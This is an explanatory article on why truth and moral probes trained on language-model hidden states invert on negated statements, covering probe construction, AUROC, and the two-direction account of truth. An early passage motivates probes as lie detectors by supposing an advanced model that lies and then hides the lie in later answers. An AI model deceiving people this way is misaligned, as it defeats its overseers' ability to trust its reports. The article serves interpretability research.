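# How truth probes and moral probes in language models fail on negated and reframed statements

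## What does a truth probe or a moral probe measure?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A truth probe sorts true statements from false ones. A moral probe sorts acceptable acts from wrong ones or, when the name is used more loosely, sentences about moral matters from neutral sentences. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the technique to work from 2015 that tried to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words from the vectors that represented them. Researchers have since applied it to many models and properties.

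Truth probes are of interest because a model may output a false statement while its internal state still represents that statement as false. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) set out to build a lie detector on this basis. They reasoned that an advanced model that has just lied will try to hide the lie in its later answers, so a detector has to examine the model's internal state.

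Many truth probes classify plain sentences as true or false almost perfectly but do badly on sentences containing "not", and some reverse their answers. Researchers have documented this failure at length for truth probes but much less for moral probes. It suggests that the probe measures something other than the model's judgment of the whole sentence. To find out what it measures, we need to know how people build probes and what the labels in the training set could stand for.

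### Making a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which the next layer updates with information from earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. It can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where a vector represents a direction.

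Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a recipe that is close to standard for truth probes. They start from 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and run each one through the model. The model stays frozen, meaning that nothing in the procedure changes its weights. From each run they keep the hidden state at the final token after a chosen layer, and pair it with the label of the sentence. They train the probe on 1,116 of these labelled vectors (70%) and set 478 aside for testing. The probe itself is a logistic classifier:

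p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the mean of the training hidden states, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe subtracts μ from h, multiplies each resulting number by its weight and adds up the products to get a score. The function σ turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts w so that these probabilities fit the training labels, and the resulting w is the probe's truth direction at that layer. Many linear probes also add a constant to the score, which moves the cut-off between "true" and "false". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the general formula with this constant.

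One can also get a direction without training. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the hidden states of the true sentences and subtract the average for the false ones. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, and that the true sentences averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0), so the second number would not affect the score. A new sentence with the hidden state (2.5, 4) lies (0.5, 3) away from the overall mean of (2, 1), so its score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, which σ turns into 0.73. In the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, these difference-of-means probes classified about as accurately as logistic ones. They argue that logistic regression, because it finds the best boundary between the two classes, can tilt away from the feature of interest when another feature overlaps with it.

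The choice of which token to probe matters, and Marks and Tegmark made it by experiment. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, in a prompt that called for TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced hidden states one at a time with those from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far each replacement moved the answer towards TRUE. Replacing the hidden states at the city's name and at the end of the prompt moved the answer, as expected. Replacing those at the statement's last word and closing punctuation also moved it, which suggests that information about the whole statement collects there.

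Another advantage of reading the full stop is that "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." both end in it, so a difference between the two hidden states at that token cannot come from the token itself. As a check, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, dropped the full stop. On average across six models, the fitted direction then separated true from false slightly better than chance even at the input, before the first layer, because it was picking up the identity of the last word.

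Researchers build moral probes much as they build truth probes, but with different sentences and sometimes a different way of reading the tokens. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used 240 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one controlled respect, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". At each layer, a linear classifier learns to distinguish the moral sentence from the neutral one from the average hidden state of each sentence's tokens. On OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with published training snapshots, these probes averaged about 95% accuracy across layers by training step 4,000, which is very early.

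*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes a finer version, with a separate probe for each of six kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) at each of 16 layers. The direction for a concern is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Neither of these training sets has labels for "acceptable" or "wrong", so a high score on "She betrayed the woman" means that the sentence resembles the moral half of the training set, not that the probe has classified betrayal as wrong.

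A good score on held-out sentences shows that the hidden state contains information from which a weighted sum can recover the label. Belinkov cautions that the score depends on the probing dataset as well as the model, and that it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The dependence on the dataset matters more here because held-out sentences usually come from the same template as the training sentences, so any shortcut that works on the training sentences also works on the held-out ones.

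### AUROC, transfer and inversion

The usual measure of a truth probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as one half. For example, if three true sentences score 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, and three false ones score 0.5, −1.0 and −2.0, there are nine pairs of one true and one false sentence. The true sentence scores higher in every pair except −0.5 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. If every score changed its sign, the true sentence would score higher in only one of the nine pairs, and the AUROC would fall to 0.11.

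Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on a cut-off. Adding 10 to all six scores in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.89, because the order has not changed, but a cut-off at zero now labels every sentence true and accuracy drops to 50%. The word "not" can likewise shift all the scores of a set up or down, and Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs. Such a shift can lower accuracy by itself, but AUROC falls only if the order gets worse.

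Transfer is a probe's performance on a kind of sentence that was not in its training data. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) test transfer on six topics. For each topic, they train on affirmative statements and test on the negated versions, so the facts stay the same and only the syntax differs. They count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalization, which is a low threshold because a probe at 0.55 would pass and still be nearly useless.

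A probe can fall below the bar in two ways. If its AUROC is near 0.5, its scores carry hardly any information about which sentences are true. An AUROC near 0 means that the scores are informative but reversed, with false sentences usually scoring higher than true ones. This is called inversion. Vicidomini found an example in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, by fitting a direction on affirmative statements. The probe's AUROC was 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so a random true negated statement outscored a random false one only about 8% of the time. Flipping the probe's sign for negated statements would raise that AUROC to 0.921, making it a good classifier. The probe had therefore found a real and stable feature of the hidden states, which correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones.

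### Core claim, polarity and verdict

A truth label might follow any of three properties of a sentence. The first is the value of its core claim, which is the sentence without any negation. The second is its polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. The third is its verdict, the judgment that fits the whole sentence, including any negation.

Write +1 for a true core claim and −1 for a false one, +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and +1 for a sentence that is true as a whole and −1 for one that is false. For simple factual sentences the three numbers then obey one rule:

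verdict = core claim × polarity

A statement's verdict is the product of its core claim (+1 if true, −1 if false) and its polarity (+1 if affirmative, −1 if negated). "Paris is in France" affirms a true claim, so the verdict is (+1) × (+1) = +1, true. "Paris is not in France" negates the same claim, so the verdict is (+1) × (−1) = −1, false. "Paris is in Japan" affirms a false claim, so the verdict is (−1) × (+1) = −1, false. "Paris is not in Japan" negates that false claim, so the verdict is (−1) × (−1) = +1, true.

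The table shows three hypothetical ideal probes, each of which outputs exactly one of these numbers as its score. It gives their scores on the four sentences and, below them, the AUROC each would get for telling true sentences from false ones.

| | Probe that reads the core claim | Probe that reads polarity | Probe that reads the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
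| "Paris is in Japan" (false) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Japan" (true) | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| AUROC, affirmative sentences | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUROC, negated sentences | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUROC, all four together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The core-claim and verdict columns are identical for the two affirmative sentences. They would stay identical with a thousand more cities, because the core claim of an affirmative sentence is the whole sentence. A training set of affirmative sentences therefore has the same labels whether its makers had core claims or verdicts in mind, and no fitting method can recover a distinction that the labels do not contain. Testing on held-out affirmative sentences does not help, because both probes score 1 on them. Training only on negated sentences leaves the same problem, because the verdict is then always the opposite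 of the core claim.

On negated sentences, the probe that tracks verdicts still has an AUROC of 1, while the one that tracks core claims falls to 0. Vicidomini measured values within a few hundredths of these. A real probe's direction can pick up some of each quantity, and its AUROC on negated sentences can then fall anywhere in between.

A single AUROC over all four sentences hides what the core-claim probe in the bottom row has learned. The probe gives +1 and −1 to the two true sentences, and +1 and −1 to the two false ones. Of the four possible true-false pairs, it ranks one correctly and one incorrectly, and ties two, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that had learned nothing, or one that read only polarity, would also score 0.5, although the core-claim probe is right on every affirmative sentence and wrong on every negated one. Distinguishing it from those probes requires separate figures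 for affirmative and negated sentences.

Names in the literature can obscure the same distinction. Bürger and colleagues also use the +1 and −1 coding, and one of the two truth directions they fit follows the product of verdict and polarity. That product is the value of the core claim, since polarity times polarity is always 1. Poulis and colleagues call this the polarity direction, but a probe that read only polarity would score 0.5 on negated sentences, far from the score that inversion would produce.

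The verdict is the product of the core claim c and the polarity p, so a linear probe cannot compute it from those two quantities alone. Suppose a probe scored each sentence as a·c + b·p + k, with any weights a and b and any constant k. Both true sentences need a positive score, so a + b + k > 0 for "Paris is in France" and −a − b + k > 0 for "Paris is not in Japan". Adding these gives k > 0. Both false sentences need a negative score, so a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, and adding these gives k < 0. No constant satisfies both conditions. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or. So when a linear probe does sort a balanced mix of new affirmative and negated sentences, the model must have combined c and p already, and the hidden state must contain something that tracks the verdict. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes here, since a more flexible classifier could do the multiplication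 itself.

A probe can produce the scores in the core-claim column even if the model's hidden state contains no judgment of the claim. Marks and Tegmark give the example of "close association", such as the link between "Beijing" and "China", which would correlate with truth in plain sentences about cities and correlate negatively with it in negated ones. The probability of the text behaves similarly. In LLaMA-2-70B, the log probability of a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave "France" the highest probability of any country. Inverted scores on negated statements therefore rule out a probe that reads only verdicts, but they don't establish which of these other features the probe has found.

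### The same table for a moral sentence

Suppose a moral probe is trained on the labels "acceptable" (+1) and "wrong" (−1), then tested on "She harmed the child" and "She did not harm the child". Both sentences have the same core claim, that she harmed the child, which is labeled −1. Polarity is +1 for the first sentence and −1 for the second. If the product rule carries over, multiplying core claim by polarity gives verdicts of −1 and +1. A probe that measures core claims would therefore label both sentences wrong, while one that measures verdicts would label only the first wrong. The rule carries over only roughly because moral labels are less simple than factual ones. Refraining from a wrong is not always commendable, and failing to do a good deed is not always wrong.

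The table does not apply in this form to a probe that separates moral from neutral text, as in the betrayed and greeted pairs. Both sentences about the child concern harm, so high scores for both would be correct, but they would not show that both sentences describe wrongdoing.

The moral case is also harder for a reason unrelated to negation. In a dataset that pairs cities with right and wrong countries, "France" appears in both true and false sentences, so even a probe that reads only the core claim needs the relation between the city and the country. "Harmed" is a lexical cue, a word that predicts the label whatever the sentence says about it. A probe that detects only that word would produce the results in the core-claim column for both sentences about the child. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that a linear probe can separate the moral and neutral pairs using the statistics of single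 tokens. Averaging over all tokens makes this even easier, because the average includes the hidden state at the loaded word.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, describe the same confusion in prompts that call for a moral judgment. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A part of the model that responds to such prompts may be responding to any of these features, and testing more prompts of the same kind will not reveal which. Their remedy, which resembles crossing claims with negation, is to add prompts that call for a judgment by another standard, such as etiquette or prudence, and to show every prompt with and without the word "morally".

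## What happens when a truth probe trained on plain statements meets "not"?

Tests of truth probes on negated sentences began with a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, built to detect false sentences from a language model's hidden states, including sentences the model had just written. They compiled 6,084 short sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they wrote a true sentence from one row of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by taking the value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34").

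Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. This makes it more flexible than a linear probe, and with suitable training data it could learn to multiply core claim by polarity. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not rely on patterns specific to one topic. On OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, average accuracy peaked at 71%, at layer 20 of 32, compared with about 54% from asking the model directly with a few worked examples in the prompt. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy peaked at 83%, at layer 16, where it ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities.

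Testing on a new topic does test transfer, but hardly any of these sentences contained a negation, so a probe could fit the training labels by tracking either the core claim or the truth of the whole sentence. Azaria and Mitchell reported the classifier's scores for two negated sentences outside the dataset. "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" scored 0.08, against 0.9985 for the affirmative version, and "Humans don't need water" scored 0.03. Both sentences are false, so the low scores are right, and a probe that tracked only core claims would have scored both high. But a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done equally well, and only true negated sentences could have revealed this.

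### The classifier on negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran the missing test in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and added a seventh topic with 10,000 sentences about capitals. They took the hidden state at the last word of each sentence, after layers 52, 56 and 60, and kept the best of ten training runs. Accuracy on held-out affirmative topics ranged from 69% to 97%.

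They made the new test sets by negating sentences from two of the topics, facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences in each set were true. In one round, they trained probes on every affirmative topic except the one being tested. In another, they trained on all seven affirmative topics plus the negated sentences from the other test topic. For example, a probe tested on negated facts had been trained on the affirmative versions of those facts and on negated sentences about companies. The table gives the accuracies.

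| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Facts, negated | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Facts, negated, with negated companies in training | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies, affirmative | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Companies, negated | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Companies, negated, with negated facts in training | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

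Without negated sentences in training, five of the six accuracies on negated sentences fall below one half. That is informative even though Levinstein and Herrmann report no AUROC for these probes. Let T be the share of true sentences that a probe labels true, and F the share of false sentences that it also labels true. On a set that is half true and half false,

accuracy = ½ + ½ (T − F)

An accuracy of 0.373 means that T − F is about −0.25, so the probe labelled false negated statements "true" about 25 percentage points more often than true ones. A shifted cut-off alone cannot cause this, because if a probe ranks true sentences above false ones, the worst cut-off gives every sentence the same label, for an accuracy of 0.5. The probe's answers at this cut-off are therefore partly reversed. This accuracy doesn't show how far the whole ranking is reversed, because it is measured at a single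 cut-off, while AUROC depends on all of them.

The same arithmetic narrows down what the probe could have learned. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that coincide with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and easily verified online" and "commonly believed". A probe that tracked "true and contains no negation" would label every negated sentence false and score 0.5. To score 0.373 on negated facts, the probe must have tracked something that tends to give the wrong answer for negated sentences, as whether the core claim is true does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adds that a probe that tracks only a correlate of truth still shows that the hidden states carry information about truth, if only indirectly.

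After Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to the training data, accuracy rose to between 0.53 and 0.63. The probes may have ranked the statements poorly, or ranked them fairly well but used the wrong cut-off. Azaria and Mitchell had found a cut-off problem without any negation when they tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. At layer 28 the AUROC was 0.76 but accuracy was only 64%, because the classifier called about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, which averaged 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Without AUROCs for the negated facts, we can't tell how much a similar correction would have helped there.

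Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that needs no truth labels, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022. CCS takes pairs made of a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give the two members probabilities p₊ and p₋ that add up to 1 and lie near the extremes. For each pair it minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

A probe that output 1 for the true member of each pair and 0 for the false one would bring this loss to zero, but so would a probe that output 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by standardising the affirmative and negated hidden states separately, but the probes trained on LLaMA 30b still learned to separate sentences by polarity. At layer 56, they gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, while their accuracy was 57%.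 (The floor for CCS is 50%, since the method leaves open which end of the scale means "true".) The CCS probes therefore performed near chance, whereas the failure in the table was inversion.

### Training on statements together with their opposites

Some sentences in these tests were ambiguous, and others may have relied on facts LLaMA had not learned, so Marks and Tegmark wrote simpler ones. Their plain set follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", and the negated set inserts "not". They built a similar pair from sentences about what Spanish words mean, and another from "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the truth value as negation does, but without using "not". They trained probes on one set, or on a set and its opposite, and tested them on all the others, in Llama-2 models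 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a re-examination of published probing results, compares some of these accuracies with a floor, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same sentences using only their wording, not the model's hidden states. The accuracies in the table are for difference-of-means probes.

| Training set | Test set | Wording-only floor | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
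|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The floors fall below one half because the negated cities are the same cities and countries with the labels reversed, so whatever a classifier memorises about the plain sentences counts against it. The number comparisons are an extreme case. A rule that subtracts the second number from the first gets every "larger than" sentence right and, unless it accounts for the changed word, every "smaller than" sentence wrong. The 13B probe did almost as badly on "smaller than", at 0.07, but its 0.75 on negated cities is partial transfer in the right direction. The 70B probe had the opposite pattern, scoring near chance on "smaller than" and reversing on negated cities, where it did about as well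 as the classifier that never saw the model.

A shifted cut-off probably doesn't explain any of these results. Marks and Tegmark subtract the mean from the hidden states and use probes with no added constant, so any shift that "not" applies equally to a whole set of sentences cancels out.

Probes trained on both plain and negated statements did far better. They scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated sentences about Spanish vocabulary, although their training data was only about cities. Marks and Tegmark's hypothesis is that hidden states contain one feature that correlates with truth in all statements and another, such as close association, whose correlation with truth reverses under negation.

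As an invented example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is the verdict, +1 or −1, and the second is the association, +2 if the city and country belong together and −2 if they do not.

- In plain sentences the true ones sit at (1, 2) and the false ones at (−1, −2). The difference of means is (2, 4).
- "Paris is not in Japan" is true but has a weak association, so it sits at (1, −2). Its score is 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6.
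- "Paris is not in France" is false and sits at (−1, 2), with a score of +6. The probe is inverted.
- With both polarities in training, the true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The direction becomes (2, 0), and the two negated sentences score +2 and −2, as they should.

If the association had a value of only 0.5 instead of 2, the first direction would be (2, 1). "Paris is not in Japan" would then score 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and "Paris is not in France" would score −1.5, so the probe would transfer to negated sentences without training on any. Training only on plain sentences therefore does not guarantee inversion. The outcome depends on which feature is stronger in the hidden states given to the probe, which may be why the results for the two models differ.

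A probe might also track the probability of the text, which is closely related to association. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability is 0.95 for the Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negations. To test how well a probe could do using probability alone, Marks and Tegmark trained one on 10,000 pieces of text that make no factual claim, half ending in LLaMA-13B's most likely next token and half in its hundredth most likely. This probe was accurate on the plain translations but did worse than chance on the sets where probable statements tend to be false. A probe that reached 0.99 on the negated translations can't have been relying on probability, because the true statements in that set tend to be the less probable ones. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that a linear probe can find something close to the verdict on whether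 a statement is true.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. While a Llama-2 model judged a statement about Spanish vocabulary, they added a probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the answer moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from plain cities scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. Adding negated cities to the training data raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.97. But for the number sentences, adding "smaller than" to "larger than" lowered the scores from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, even though it made the probe more accurate on the same Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark call this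 surprising and don't explain it. Evidently, a direction that classifies better does not always have more influence on the model's answers.

### Six topics and eight models

Levinstein and Herrmann attributed the failures to what the probes learned, but *Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that the weaker models have no consistent truth direction for a probe to find. To test this, the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The statements covered animal classes, cities, element symbols, facts, inventors and Spanish translations. The researchers used three kinds of linear probe and Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network on four Llama models, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions or chat.

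The number of topics on which the probes passed rose with the capability of the model.

| Model | Base version | Chat or instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that the original classifier failed because it was a neural network rather than a linear probe. The researchers also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes on plain statements about animals. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes' earlier performance depended on something the model had learned.

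A pass in this table is any AUROC above 0.5, which makes the middle rows hard to interpret. A probe with random scores would pass about half of the topics on average, and would pass four or more of the six about a third of the time. The Llama-2-7B row is easier to interpret because the probe failed on all six topics. If its AUROCs were scattered randomly around 0.5, that would happen once in 64 tries, assuming the topics are independent, which is only roughly true. This suggests that something pushes the AUROCs below 0.5, as inversion would. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a shifted threshold did not affect any of these results.

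The test also used only one layer of each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. In Llama-2-7B, this separation had a clear peak only for the Spanish translations. For the other five topics, the hidden states at the chosen layer may have held little information about truth for any probe to transfer.

### Training and testing on negated sentences

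All the tests so far trained a probe on one kind of sentence and tested it on another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that such tests reveal little about the model, since a probe can fail to transfer even when the hidden states separate true from false perfectly well. They reworded whole datasets, then both trained and tested their probes on the reworded sentences. The rewordings were negation (generated by a software library), typing errors, stray punctuation, translation into French and Spanish, and inverted word order like that of the film character Yoda.

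Linear and non-linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences before any rewording. Most rewordings lowered the AUROCs, especially translation, but negation left them unchanged. Haller and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are robust to negation, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found come from the trained probe.

The unchanged AUROC shows that "not" does not destroy the information the probe needs, but it can't show that the model has combined "not" with the core claim. A negated sentence is true exactly when its core claim is false. Suppose the model ignored "not" and its hidden states held only the truth value of the core claim. A probe trained on negated sentences would learn to give that value a negative weight, and would separate true from false as well as before.

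Another of Haller and colleagues' measures, P(True), does require the combination. They gave the model six worked examples, asked it whether each statement was correct, and recorded the probability it assigned to "correct". P(True) has no training step in which a sign could flip, yet its AUROC dropped noticeably on negated sentences. The model's answers therefore lost some of the distinction between true and false that probes could still recover from its hidden states.

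*Represented but misread* (2026) reports both kinds of test on the same negated statements about geography, in the open models OLMo 2 and Apertus. In the base models, probes could separate true negated statements from false ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But a probe trained on simple affirmative statements tended to score the false negated statements higher than the true ones. Its d′ was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, where d′ is the number of standard deviations between the average scores of true and false statements, and is negative when the false ones score higher. If the two sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, these values would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16.

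So one probe can recover the truth perfectly from the same hidden states that make another probe invert. *Represented but misread* attributes this to the base models' direction tracking only how well the city matched the country, with or without "not". The models' own answers were also poor. OLMo 2's answers separated true statements from false ones only weakly (d′ = 0.80), and Apertus's ranked false statements above true ones (d′ = −0.88). However, the paper did not test whether the answers followed the probe's direction sentence by sentence.

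After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on examples of good responses, the probe trained on simple statements separated true negated statements from false ones in the right direction. Its d′ became positive, at 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the AUROCs would be about 0.69 and 0.98.

### Where the results agree and where they conflict

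Probes trained only on affirmative sentences can reverse true and false on negated ones. This happens with both neural-network and linear probes and in several model families, and it shows up both in accuracy and in measures that don't depend on the classification threshold. It isn't universal, since Marks and Tegmark's 13B probe correctly classified three quarters of negated statements about cities. Probes whose training data includes negated sentences can often separate true from false very well, so the failures don't mean that "not" has erased the facts from the hidden states.

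Results differ on how much negated training data helps. It raised accuracy barely above chance in Levinstein and Herrmann's study, while in Marks and Tegmark's it raised accuracy on a new topic close to 100%. The proportions of the training sets probably explain part of this difference. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated sentences about companies to more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3% of the total were negated. A probe could classify nearly all of that data correctly while ignoring negation. In Marks and Tegmark's combined set, half the sentences were negated, so a feature that reverses under negation was no help at all. The studies also differ in the model, the layer, the token and the clarity of the sentences, and no experiment here varies these one at a time.

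Results also conflict on model size. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* links consistent directions to capability, but in Marks and Tegmark's test on negated cities, the 70B model did much worse than the 13B model. One study used Llama-2-70B and the other Llama-3.1-70B. The two teams also chose layers separately, and that choice can greatly change the result. Poulis and colleagues found AUROCs near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 of one model, but good transfer in its middle layers. A difference between two models, each probed at a single layer, may therefore be due more to the layers than to the models.

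The effect of fine-tuning is also unclear. It reversed the sign in OLMo 2 and Apertus, but in three of the four Llama pairs the base and tuned versions passed the same number of topics. Both findings can be true, because the number of AUROCs above 0.5 would not change if one rose from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.95.

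## Why does a truth probe invert at some layers and work at others?

A probe trained on affirmative statements can invert on negated statements at one layer of a model and classify them correctly several layers later. Bürger and colleagues explain the inversion with two directions in the hidden states, similar to the two features Marks and Tegmark hypothesized. Their equation for the hidden state makes it possible to work out when a probe will invert.

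### Two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues approximate the hidden state h of a statement as a sum of three vectors:

h ≈ μ + v · t_G + v · p · t_P

Here v is the verdict and p the polarity, each coded as +1 or −1 as before. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one, which reverses under negation. The product v · p equals the value of the core claim, c, so the last term is simply c · t_P. The four sentences about Paris then have these hidden states:

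| Sentence | v | c | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | +1 | +1 | μ + t_G + t_P |
| "Paris is in Japan" | −1 | −1 | μ − t_G − t_P |
| "Paris is not in France" | −1 | +1 | μ − t_G + t_P |
| "Paris is not in Japan" | +1 | −1 | μ + t_G − t_P |

The word "not" also shifts the hidden state, whether the sentence is true or false. Bürger and colleagues average the affirmative and negated statements on each topic separately, so μ includes that shift. The direction t_P therefore reflects whether the core claim is true (whether Paris goes with the country named), not whether the sentence contains "not".

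They fitted the two vectors, t_G and t_P, to hidden states from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where true and false statements were furthest apart, by minimising the total squared error of the approximation. They used five of their six topics at a time for fitting and tested on the sixth. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

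These two directions account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw hidden states, most of which is unrelated to truth. When Bürger and colleagues subtracted μ and averaged the true and the false statements of each topic separately, two directions almost identical to t_G and t_P explained more than 60% of the remaining variance. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no third direction of similar size. The team also found a similar pair of directions in five other models, including Mistral-7B and two Gemma models from Google.

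Statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" don't fit the equation. They are affirmative, so the true and false ones should separate along both t_G and t_P, but they separate only along t_G. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model represents these statements as neither affirmative nor negated. Alternatively, t_P may partly reflect how closely a city and a country are associated, and two numbers have no comparable association.

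Coding true as +1 and false as −1 is also a simplification. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the directions for "is true" and "is false", averaged over 16 models, are not exact opposites.

### Why the affirmative probe can reverse

The equation predicts what a difference-of-means probe will do. Among affirmative sentences, the true ones average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones μ − t_G − t_P. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2(t_G + t_P). The factor of 2 does not change the order of any scores, so we can take the probe's direction to be

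w = t_G + t_P

Among negated sentences, the average true hidden state minus the average false one is 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their average scores is therefore

w · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

where |t| is the length of a vector. The terms containing both vectors cancel, so the result holds whatever the angle between them. If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and false negated sentences score higher on average. If the two are equally long, the gap is zero. On affirmative sentences the gap is 2|t_G + t_P|², which cannot be negative.

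Real hidden states scatter around these averages. The formula for the gap assumes only that the scatter averages to zero within each of the four groups. Turning the gap into an AUROC takes a stronger assumption, for example that the scatter follows the same bell curve in every direction and for every group. With a standard deviation of 1,

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 · |w|))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

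In the earlier example of verdict and association, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), so w is (1, 2), with length √5. The gap on negated sentences is 2(1 − 4) = −6. Dividing by √2 · √5 gives −1.90, and the AUROC is 0.03. The table shows the same calculation with a shorter t_P.

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
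| 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A long t_P helps a probe on affirmative sentences but hurts it on negated ones, so the best probe on affirmative sentences is the worst on negated ones. Choosing a probe or layer by its score on affirmative sentences can therefore favour one that inverts on negated sentences.

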